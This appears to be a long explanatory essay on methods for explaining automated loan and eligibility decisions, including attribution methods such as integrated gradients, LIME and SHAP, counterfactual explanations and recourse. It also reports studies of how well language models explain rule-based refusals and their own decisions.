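The baseline represents the absence of information, for example a black image. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline into the real one. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of ½ × 2 = 1, which is exactly what it contributed.

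That result is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms like this one rather than from experiments because, when an attribution looked odd, they could not tell whether the method, the model, or the unnatural test inputs were at fault. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they provide sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely.

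Even a flawless proof of this kind does not show that the axioms describe a good explanation. Suppose a lender rates income and credit history separately and uses only the lower rating. An applicant has ratings of 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients attributes the entire result to the rating of 1. Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, attribute half to each rating. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

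### LIME's local fit

Gradients are no help with the tree models that dominate credit scoring. The output of a tree moves in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME that needs no access to the inside of a model, only the ability to run it. For a refused applicant it works roughly like this:

1. The software makes several thousand variants of her application by changing some of the details.
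2. It runs the model f on every variant z and records the score f(z).
3. It gives each variant a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from her real application x. Close variants count for more.
4. It fits a linear model g with at most K features to the recorded scores, by making Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² as small as possible.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. K limits the number of features because, as Ribeiro and colleagues say, nobody can understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is shown.

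LIME has helped find broken models. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. The explanation for one post highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who sees this knows that the accuracy figure is not a reliable guide to how the classifier would do on posts from outside this collection.

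A rough indication is less useful to an applicant, since she gets one explanation and cannot compare it with others. Because step 1 is random, two runs can produce different coefficients for the same refusal, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this source of uncertainty. Someone also has to choose σ, which determines what counts as close to her case. If the model is highly nonlinear even among people very similar to her, no linear fit will be faithful, though the software can report how poor the fit is.

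### Shapley values and the refused loan

SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its definition of a contribution from game theory. Shapley values divide the winnings of a team among its players according to what each player adds, averaged over all the orders in which the players could have joined. With M features as the players, the value of feature i is

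φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the model's average output given only the features in S, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those features come before i.

Suppose the bank's model predicts the risk of default from income and credit history alone. The average risk in a reference group of borrowers is 0.2 and the applicant's is 0.8, which leaves a difference of 0.6 to divide between the two inputs. If the software replaces each group member's income with hers but keeps their credit histories, the average risk rises by 0.3. If it replaces only their credit histories, the average rises by 0.1. If it replaces both, the average rises by 0.6.

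Income adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 if it comes second, for an average of 0.4. Credit history adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 if it comes second, for an average of 0.2. The two averages add up to 0.6, and the bank tells her that her income was the main reason.

Now the bank uses a different reference group, whose average risk is also 0.2. Compared with this group, her income alone raises the risk by 0.1, her credit history alone by 0.3, and both together by 0.6.

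| Reference group | Income alone | Credit history alone | Both | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of credit history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-paid people with short credit histories | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Modestly paid people with long credit histories | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

As with the scorecard, the main reason changed, here from her income to her credit history, because the bank used a different comparison group. Her income stands out among well-paid people, while her short credit history stands out among long-standing borrowers. Neither explanation is false, because each gives the reason her risk was higher than a particular group's.

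A reason is therefore incomplete unless it states the reference. A bank that wanted to avoid discussing postcodes could choose a reference group in which her postcode was typical. The European Court's phrase "actually applied" would not obviously rule this out, since both rows of the table describe the model the bank actually applied. If the explanation named the group ("compared with borrowers we accepted last year"), she could at least object to the comparison.

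Integrated gradients has the same difficulty because its formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between a detail's value in the input and its value in the baseline. If the two values are the same, the score is zero, whatever the model does with that detail. With a black baseline, the black fur of a cat can never count towards the answer "cat". Black is at least a conventional baseline for images, but zero is hardly a neutral value for income.

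Lundberg and Lee's main theoretical argument is that only Shapley values satisfy three properties at once. The scores must add up to the output (local accuracy), a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. For a linear model with independent features, each score is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times its distance from the average. For a scorecard, this is the gap in points that American lenders already use to select reasons. For other models, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features form more than a million subsets, so in practice the software samples some of them. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if the variants get a particular set of weights.

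Correlated features cause more serious trouble. To compute v(S), the software has to fill in values for the features outside S, and it usually does so as if all features were independent. It may then run the model on combinations that the training data did not cover, such as a surgeon's income with a student's employment record. The alternative is to fill in only values that fit her features in S, but this version of SHAP can give a large score to a feature the model never uses. Her postcode, for instance, could get one merely because it predicts her income.

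*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes the problem with correlated features more general. It proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Here "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair in order, which is unrelated to completeness in integrated gradients. The core of the proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. It starts from the fact that a lender can usually train many models that are equally accurate but rely on different members of a correlated pair. If one version relies more on income and the next more on rent, a ranking that stays the same after retraining misdescribes one of them. The bank can still give a faithful ranking for the model that refused her, but it can't present that ranking as a fact about creditworthiness that would hold after the next update.

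### How attributions do in tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test that any explanation of a model should pass. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained. A saliency map that explains what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM did change. But maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, did not change however many layers were randomized.

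In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels, reaching above 95% accuracy on the training set. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. The researchers compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

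Integrated gradients fell somewhere in between. After the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, a viewer could still see the bird in the map, although the scores were scrambled. With the sign of each score included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The bird's outline survives because the method multiplies by the input, and a person who judges the map by eye can mistake that outline for evidence about the network.

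*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. If a picture contains one object in the middle, almost any map will highlight that object, whether or not the network is any good. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, so it passed the test. This partly restores the method's credibility, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a single map of an ordinary photograph.

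Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which examined whether explanation methods agree with each other. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one explanation and against it according to another.

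Krishna and colleagues measured how much six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, disagreed on four datasets. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also appear in the same position. If one method lists income, debt and age, and another lists debt, income and postcode, their feature agreement is two thirds and their rank agreement is zero. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The methods disagreed more on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features, than on criminal-justice data with seven features. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for large patches of the image. But for single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients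 and a smoothed version of the gradient was 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is expected, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things. But people who use them often treat them as if they measured the same thing. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more. That would spare practitioners the choice, though two methods can agree and both be wrong. Companies can also manipulate attributions, for instance to make a biased model look fair.

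### What the scores cannot tell an applicant

Completeness makes integrated gradients and SHAP look rigorous, but it also causes a serious weakness. If a model uses only income, then income's score is the whole difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the reference group's average, f(x) − E[f(X)]. That score is zero if her predicted risk equals the average, even though the model may be so steep at her income that another 100 euros a month would get her the loan. A score of zero doesn't mean that the feature makes no difference, and a positive score doesn't mean that more of the feature would raise the output.

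Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a theorem. It covers every method that is complete and also linear, which means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. Suppose someone wants to infer from the scores whether a higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk. Call the rate of correct answers for models where it raises the risk the sensitivity, and the rate for models where it lowers the risk the specificity, each taken in the worst case. Then

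specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than chance. In the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues construct two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but get the same score, because their differences far from her exactly compensate. The score combines the model's behavior for people like her with its behavior for the reference group, so the method cannot distinguish the two models.

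The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because it requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks. Real networks may also be better behaved than the theorem suggests, since nobody trains them to be adversarial. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approvals, and computed attributions for 20 examples at a time. They checked the attributions by changing one feature and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they only consider inputs close to the example being explained. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

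Despite the theorem, SHAP values remain a correct division of the difference between her and the reference group, so they can show an applicant what set her apart from other borrowers. They cannot be relied on to show whether a different income would have changed the result, which is what the Court of Justice suggested telling CK. The table shows this even in a case favorable to SHAP. In its first row, income has a value of 0.4, but replacing her income with those of the reference group would lower the risk by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3.

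Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what question to answer, then running the model enough times to answer it. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model reacts to small changes in any of ten features, with no false alarms and over 90% of real reactions found. This takes little computing time for a credit model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 variants of the input, in under three seconds on a laptop.

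### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that banks and courts should use models people can understand directly, rather than black boxes that need a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could simply replace it. If an explanation is right for nine applicants in ten, the tenth gets a wrong one and has no way to tell. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. A saliency map, for example, shows which parts of an image a network relies on but not how it uses them.

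Rudin denies that readable models are less accurate on data in tables with meaningful columns, such as loan applications. Most people believe they are less accurate, and accept the defects described above for that reason. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, which can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A short list of if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well on data from Florida. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for some high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of the interpretable alternatives.

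Lundberg and Lee partly agree, writing that a simple model is its own best explanation. The disagreement is about how often a simple model is good enough. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the paper on credit risk, says that lenders who used one would have to give up some accuracy that they care about. But Rudin's group built an interpretable model for a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, and it was about as accurate as the black boxes. Both can be right because they concern different data. A bank can train both kinds of model and compare them on its own customers, which makes the milder proposal hard to object to.

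One deeper reply to Rudin comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who point out that a linear model with thousands of features is no more readable than a neural network, so a "simple" type of model isn't guaranteed to be interpretable. Another is Jacovi and Goldberg's view that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs testing like any other. Rudin's argument also helps little where no interpretable model performs nearly as well, most obviously in language.

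### Attention as a built-in explanation

Many language models contain an attention mechanism, which gives each input word a weight and combines the words in proportion to their weights. The weights add up to one. For a while, they seemed to explain the model's decisions. For example, if a model that judges film reviews gives "dreadful" a weight of 0.7, a reader might conclude that it judged the review negative because of that word.

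*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions on a range of language tasks. The weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of which words mattered, and very different weights could lead to the same prediction. If a model would make the same prediction about a film review while attending to "the" and "film", its attention to "dreadful" cannot be the reason for that prediction.

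Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what one expects of an explanation, and that a fair test has to take the entire model into account. The model computes its attention weights together with everything else, so swapping in other weights afterwards produces a model that nobody trained. They instead trained whole models to give the same predictions with very different attention weights. They sometimes succeeded, but a simpler model guided by those weights performed poorly. The original weights therefore seem to contain information about the task.

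This defends attention as a sign of something the model learned, but hardly as an answer to an applicant who wants to know why she was refused. An explanation can be informative without being the only one that fits. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) adds the practical objection that people who want to know which words mattered most could use a method designed to measure that. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted that attention is only one of the routes by which a word can influence the output. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, predicted that the debate would not end soon.

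### Attribution for language models

Suppose the bank gives the applicant's file to a language model and asks for a decision with a letter. All the methods so far explain a number, and the letter isn't one. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, deal with this in a system called MExGen. If the bank can see the model's internal probabilities, MExGen explains how probable the original letter y was, given the file x:

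S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

S is the average log probability of the letter's ℓ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software deletes or masks part of the file, recomputes S, and scores that part by how far S drops. If the bank rents the model from another company and sees only the text it produces, MExGen has the model write a new letter from the altered file and measures how similar the two letters are.

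Similarity between two texts is an unreliable measure of whether they give the same decision. A letter that grants the loan can share most of its words with one that refuses it, and two refusals can be worded quite differently. One of MExGen's measures uses a second model to assess whether one text follows from the other, which should catch a reversal better than counting shared words. However, the explanation of one language model then depends on the output of another.

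Length is the other obstacle, because a file of 100 sentences with 20 words each has 2,000 words, and these form too many subsets to test. MExGen scores whole sentences first, then scores individual words only in the sentences that stand out. Removing one sentence at a time takes 100 runs of the model. If three sentences stand out, scoring their 60 words takes another 60 runs, so the bank needs about 160 runs instead of 2,000. More careful variants adapt LIME and SHAP by changing only a few units at a time or only neighbouring ones, which keeps the number of runs proportional to the number of units.

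Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summaries and on questions about a given text. It identified the parts of the input that mattered to the output more reliably than two existing tools, and some of its text-only measures gave much the same explanations as the models' internal probabilities. The models were small, with 306 million to 20 billion parameters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has since run MExGen on models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to compare its scores with the models' own written reasons. The newer evaluations also mostly use small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, because reading gradients and attention weights requires access to the model itself.

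Researchers are still working out how to evaluate feature attribution methods. The usual test is to remove the words with high scores and see whether the output changes, or to keep only those words and see whether it stays the same. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in a popular version, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A method whose scores average 0.7 keeps 70% of the text, while one whose scores average 0.3 keeps 30%. The output naturally changes less when more text is kept, so the first method can appear better even if its scores are not.

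Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. On Llama and Mistral models, their own method then did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept only the important words. A bank that chose its attribution software by published faithfulness scores could have chosen one that ranked well because its attribution scores were larger.

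An attribution method can also do well on a test and still explain a decision poorly. *DMDIntel* (2026) masked the top-scoring words in a collection of hateful posts. Integrated gradients did well because masking its top words made the classifier much less accurate. But it gave high scores mainly to a few explicit slurs and missed the context the classifier also needed.

This matters more for language than for a table of figures, because words get their meaning from each other. If the applicant's file says that she "has never missed a payment", the token "missed" might score highly towards refusal and "never" against it. Neither score is a reason, and together they don't show whether the model understood the sentence or reacted to an alarming word, which the bank would want to know. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded in 2017 that they had addressed neither the interactions between inputs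 nor the logic of the network. MExGen avoids part of the problem by scoring the whole sentence, which shows the applicant where to look but not how the model interpreted it.

Many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer, so the answer depends heavily on text the model itself produced. Software that analyses only the final step may attribute the decision to the sentence "the applicant is therefore high-risk", which doesn't show which inputs led to that conclusion. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence backwards through each generated step to the original input. This method gave more faithful scores than analysing the last step alone in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%.

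Attribution can only assign credit to something in the input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the sentences that several methods had identified as the sources of generated biographies. This had a limited effect because the models could write plausible text from what they had learned in training. A language model that processes a loan file has also learned associations with employers, neighbourhoods and first names. If it refuses an applicant because of what it associates with her street, her address may get a high score, but the scores won't show the association, which is stored in the model's weights.

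## Explanations that say what would change the outcome

An applicant refused a loan may want to know what income would have got her the loan, and attribution scores cannot reliably tell her. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed answering that question directly. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because the annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if the income had been £45,000.

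Many different inputs would have led to a loan, including the data of a millionaire with no debts. Wachter and colleagues therefore want the smallest change to the applicant's data that produces the other outcome.

### Finding the nearest successful application

Let x be the real application, x′ a changed version of it, f the model and y′ the output the applicant would like. The search solves

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

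The squared term measures how far the model's output for the changed application is from the desired output, and d measures how far the changed application is from the real one. λ sets the balance between them. The software finds the best x′ for a given λ, then raises λ and tries again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. This is much like training a model, except that the software adjusts one person's data instead of the model's weights.

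The distance has to compare euros with years and numbers of credit cards. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. For income, it is the median of people's distances from the median income. Changes count for less in features that vary a lot between people. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences favours solutions that change only one or two features, which keeps the explanation short.

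Suppose our applicant earns 30,000 euros and owes 12,000, and the bank lends at a predicted risk of 0.3 or lower. She would reach 0.3 with 15,000 euros more income, with 8,000 less debt, or with half of each change. The MAD is 10,000 euros for income and 4,000 for debt.

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Income up by 15,000 | 15,000 / 10,000 = 1.5 |
| Debt down by 8,000 | 8,000 / 4,000 = 2 |
| Income up by 7,500 and debt down by 4,000 | 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 |

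The bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 45,000 euros. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it once on her application with that income, which is a much simpler test of faithfulness than any available for attribution scores. The test shows only that the statement is true, not that raising her income to 45,000 euros is the smallest change that would have been enough.

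### Why lawyers liked it

The GDPR dispute had mostly been about whether people could demand a model's internal logic. Wachter and colleagues thought that logic would help few people, and that a law requiring companies to explain it in terms laypeople could understand could rule out many standard models. They argued that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic.

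Such explanations can help people contest a decision. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but a company may hold tens of thousands of items about someone. If the bank says that an income of £30,000 led to the refusal, the applicant knows which figure to check first, and the bank doesn't have to reveal its formula. These advantages may explain why the Court of Justice later mentioned this kind of information approvingly.

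The applicant receives an explanation "without opening the black box", but the bank still needs access to the model. The search in the paper uses a gradient-based optimiser of the kind that trains neural networks, so tree models need a different search.

Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to give such explanations for favourable decisions too, and for decisions in which a human took part, which would have gone well beyond the GDPR.

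### Many true answers

The applicant would also have got the loan if she had owed 8,000 euros less, so the bank could truthfully have told her that instead. Wachter and colleagues accept that a case can have many counterfactuals. Their software searches from several random starting points and often finds different counterfactuals, and they recommend giving people a varied set rather than only the nearest one.

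Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that "nearest" has no neutral meaning. The scale comes from the lender's data and doesn't reflect how hard a change is for the applicant. If incomes vary less among another lender's customers, with a MAD of 6,000 euros, the extra income has a distance of 2.5 and the change in debt becomes the nearer one. The two lenders would then give her different advice despite using the same rule.

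The choice also gives the lender power. A real loan has an interest rate, so the lender must decide which rate the explanation is about, and it could pick the most profitable one. An applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may never find out that they could have qualified for a cheaper one.

Offering more counterfactuals, or a tool that lets applicants try out changes, would reduce this power. But Barocas and colleagues point out that enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model, which lenders hoped to avoid. They propose, at a minimum, that lenders disclose how they generate their explanations, and they suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest when generating them. Disclosure seems inexpensive, and it would at least let a consumer group compare lenders' methods.

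### Recourse

The smallest change that would alter an outcome may be one that nobody can make. Wachter and colleagues found this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average predicted score. For the black students in their examples, these included changing their race to white.

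This is valuable evidence that the model treated those students differently because of their race, but it is useless as advice. As the paper notes, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Barocas and colleagues add that a lender who highlights only what is easy to change may hide that a decision depended mostly on something the applicant cannot change. Applicants may therefore need different counterfactuals to improve their next application and to support a complaint.

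Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, dealt with the advice. They define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things she can actually alter. Their search is

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

where a is a set of changes, +1 means approval and A(x) contains only the changes that are feasible for this person. Age and marital status stay fixed, a level of education can rise but not fall, and nobody can hold half a credit card. The cost can reflect how far she would have to move relative to other people, measured in percentiles, and an expert can mark some changes as harder than others.

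For linear models, the software finds the easiest feasible change or proves that none exists, usually in under a tenth of a second. The proof matters because an ordinary counterfactual search can miss a feasible change. For other models, Ustun and colleagues suggest using a linear approximation around the person's case, which may find a workable change but can't prove that none exists.

The software can also list several options. A credit model that rejected one person would have approved them if their most recent card payment had been $790 instead of nothing, or if it had been $515 and they had had one more month of zero balance.

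Running the search for everyone a model rejects shows whether the model leaves people with no way to succeed. Ustun and colleagues did this with data on 30,000 credit card customers. They trained several versions of a model, varying a setting that controls how many features it uses. Increasing the setting hardly affected accuracy, but some people lost all recourse, and the median person who still had it needed to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles instead of 20. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. Replacing it with a record of recent defaults would let people recover over time.

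In another test, they trained a model without borrowers under 35, who often lack the credit history to appear in such data. The median young adult then had to move a feature by at least 66 percentiles to get approval, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. No individual explanation would have revealed this gap. A regulator could demand such an audit without waiting for a complaint.

### Between one application and the next

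Even a feasible change may not work, because people cannot change one fact about their lives and keep everything else the same. Barocas and colleagues consider a model that uses income and length of employment. If our applicant finds a new job at 45,000 euros, her income reaches the figure in the letter, but her length of employment drops to zero and the bank may refuse her again. If she stays in her job and waits for a raise, her income and length of employment both increase, and she might qualify with less than 45,000. The letter describes the model correctly but is misleading in both cases, and she may not know that the model uses her length of employment.

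Wachter and colleagues knew they were treating the facts as independent. They replied that an accurate causal model of people's circumstances is very hard to build, and harder to explain to a layperson. A counterfactual can include several changes at once, and it still helps someone understand or check the past decision. This is a fair defence of counterfactuals as explanations, but a weaker one for the purpose that made them popular. Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a list of the facts that must not change, which is a modest improvement. A line about not changing jobs would have warned her.

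A person who acts on an explanation can also change too much. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. Someone told to stay in their job longer might stay for five years or more and lose the advantage.

Lenders also retrain their models regularly, because the economy changes or borrowers change their behavior, perhaps in response to the lender's own explanations. An applicant who spends a year raising her income may find that the required figure has risen as well. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender keep the old model for her, or promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a fixed period.

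A promise to lend if the applicant makes the stated changes would make the bank accountable for its explanation. It would also oblige the bank to lend on last year's assessment even if a recession had begun since, so few lenders are likely to offer one. Without such a promise, the accurate wording is "you would have got the loan", because the bank is only describing a past decision.

### A true reason and a second refusal

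Language models now write many of these letters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested whether people could act on them, using decisions made by fixed rules, where a program can compute exactly what would change the outcome.

In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets are above the limit of $100,000, and it also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars it from admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, received the rules and the application. It correctly explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. The family brings its assets below the limit, applies again, and is refused again because it owns a home.

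This explanation would have passed most tests. It names a rule that led to the refusal, and a reader could correctly predict the decision from it, which is what simulatability tests measure. Arunkumar proposes a different test, called recourse validity, which an explanation passes if the person could reverse the decision by changing only the facts it cites, while still asking for the same thing.

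The answer follows from the rules. Call a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal a reason. If Δ is the set of cited facts that the person may change, the explanation gives recourse exactly when

Δ ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R

Changing the cited facts can reverse a refusal only if they include at least one fact from every independent reason for it. If they miss a reason entirely, that reason's facts stay the same and still produce a refusal. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts can reverse the refusal, the remaining facts are enough to produce it, so they contain a whole reason that the explanation left out.

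The family's two reasons, its assets and its home, have no fact in common, so the explanation has to cite both. If two reasons share a fact, citing that fact is enough. Suppose a bank refuses unemployed applicants who have large debts and also unemployed applicants who have no savings. Someone in both groups could remove both reasons for refusal by finding a job.

Arunkumar built the test from seven rule systems. Four control access to computer systems, and three determine eligibility for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of them, when a refusal had several reasons, giving one correct reason was almost never enough. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, and the formula predicts this exception.

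The test had 420 cases, half with one reason for refusal and half with several. In a few of the cases with several reasons, the person could address at most one without asking for something else. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations under various instructions. Another model extracted the facts that each explanation cited, and a program computed whether changing them could reverse the decision. Human readings of 200 sampled explanations led to the same verdict 95% of the time.

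With a standard request for two to four sentences, 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters gave recourse in 23% to 70% of the cases with several reasons. Four larger open models ranged from 44% to 97%. The five frontier models did best, from 92% for GPT-6 Luna to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Results fell as the number of independent reasons grew:

| Independent reasons | 11 small open models | Four open models with extended reasoning | Five frontier models |
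|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The frontier models had reasoned little before answering. When three of them reasoned longer about the cases with four or more reasons, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%. So strong models now fail mostly on complicated refusals, but a public agency that runs a small model to save money would still mislead many people.

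Checking whether the stated reasons are correct does not show whether an explanation would help the person. Of 17,859 explanations that cited at least one reason in full, 37% left the person without recourse. Three language models acting as judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct or nearly so, but their ratings identified which ones would help little better than chance. When Arunkumar instead had the judges rate whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna identified the helpful explanations almost perfectly, while one of the other two did much worse.

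Arunkumar instructed three small models to tell the person what to change, which made almost no difference. Instructing models to name every rule behind the refusal raised the share of cases with recourse by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had started below 90%. Computing the reasons with a program and having the model put them into words worked better still, giving recourse in 95% of cases on average for the same three small models.

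The test behind these figures is lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would change the outcome, even a change it doesn't suggest. When the three small models gave concrete advice and a program followed it exactly, the advice worked only 17% to 21% of the time.

The cases are also artificial. Arunkumar simplified the rules and counted every combination of facts equally, so the rates do not show how often real applicants receive bad advice. In many of the benefit cases, no feasible change would have helped, for instance because of the person's immigration status. The study did not measure whether the models' answers made this clear, although applicants in that position have the greatest need to know it.

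This lesson is hard for American lenders to apply because the commentary on Regulation B discourages them from giving more than four reasons. If five independent rules each led to the refusal, a notice that follows this guidance will omit at least one rule the applicant must satisfy to be approved. Arunkumar recommends naming every reason, or at least saying that there are others.

### When the model explains its own decision

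The models in that study explained a known rule system, not themselves. They could read the rules, and without that text Gemma-4-31B fell from 97% to 58%. A language model that decides on a loan by itself has no such text, so it has to predict how it would have decided a different case.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models sometimes struggled to produce counterfactuals for their own decisions. When they did produce one, their prediction for the changed input often didn't match the outcome the counterfactual was meant to produce.

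*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such answers were from the best possible ones. The researchers gave seven models simple prediction tasks, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns more than $50,000 a year. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could run a model on all of them and find the nearest input that changed its answer. They then asked the model to propose a change and tested the proposal in a new conversation, where the model could not see its first answer.

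When the models were not asked for a small change, their proposals usually worked but were larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the data in 46% of cases, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. The equivalent in the loan case would be telling the applicant that she would have been approved if she were a millionaire.

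When told to make the smallest change that would work, the models changed too little. On the income task, the share of proposals that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all tasks, the models found the nearest successful input 15% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. An applicant who followed such advice would often be refused again.

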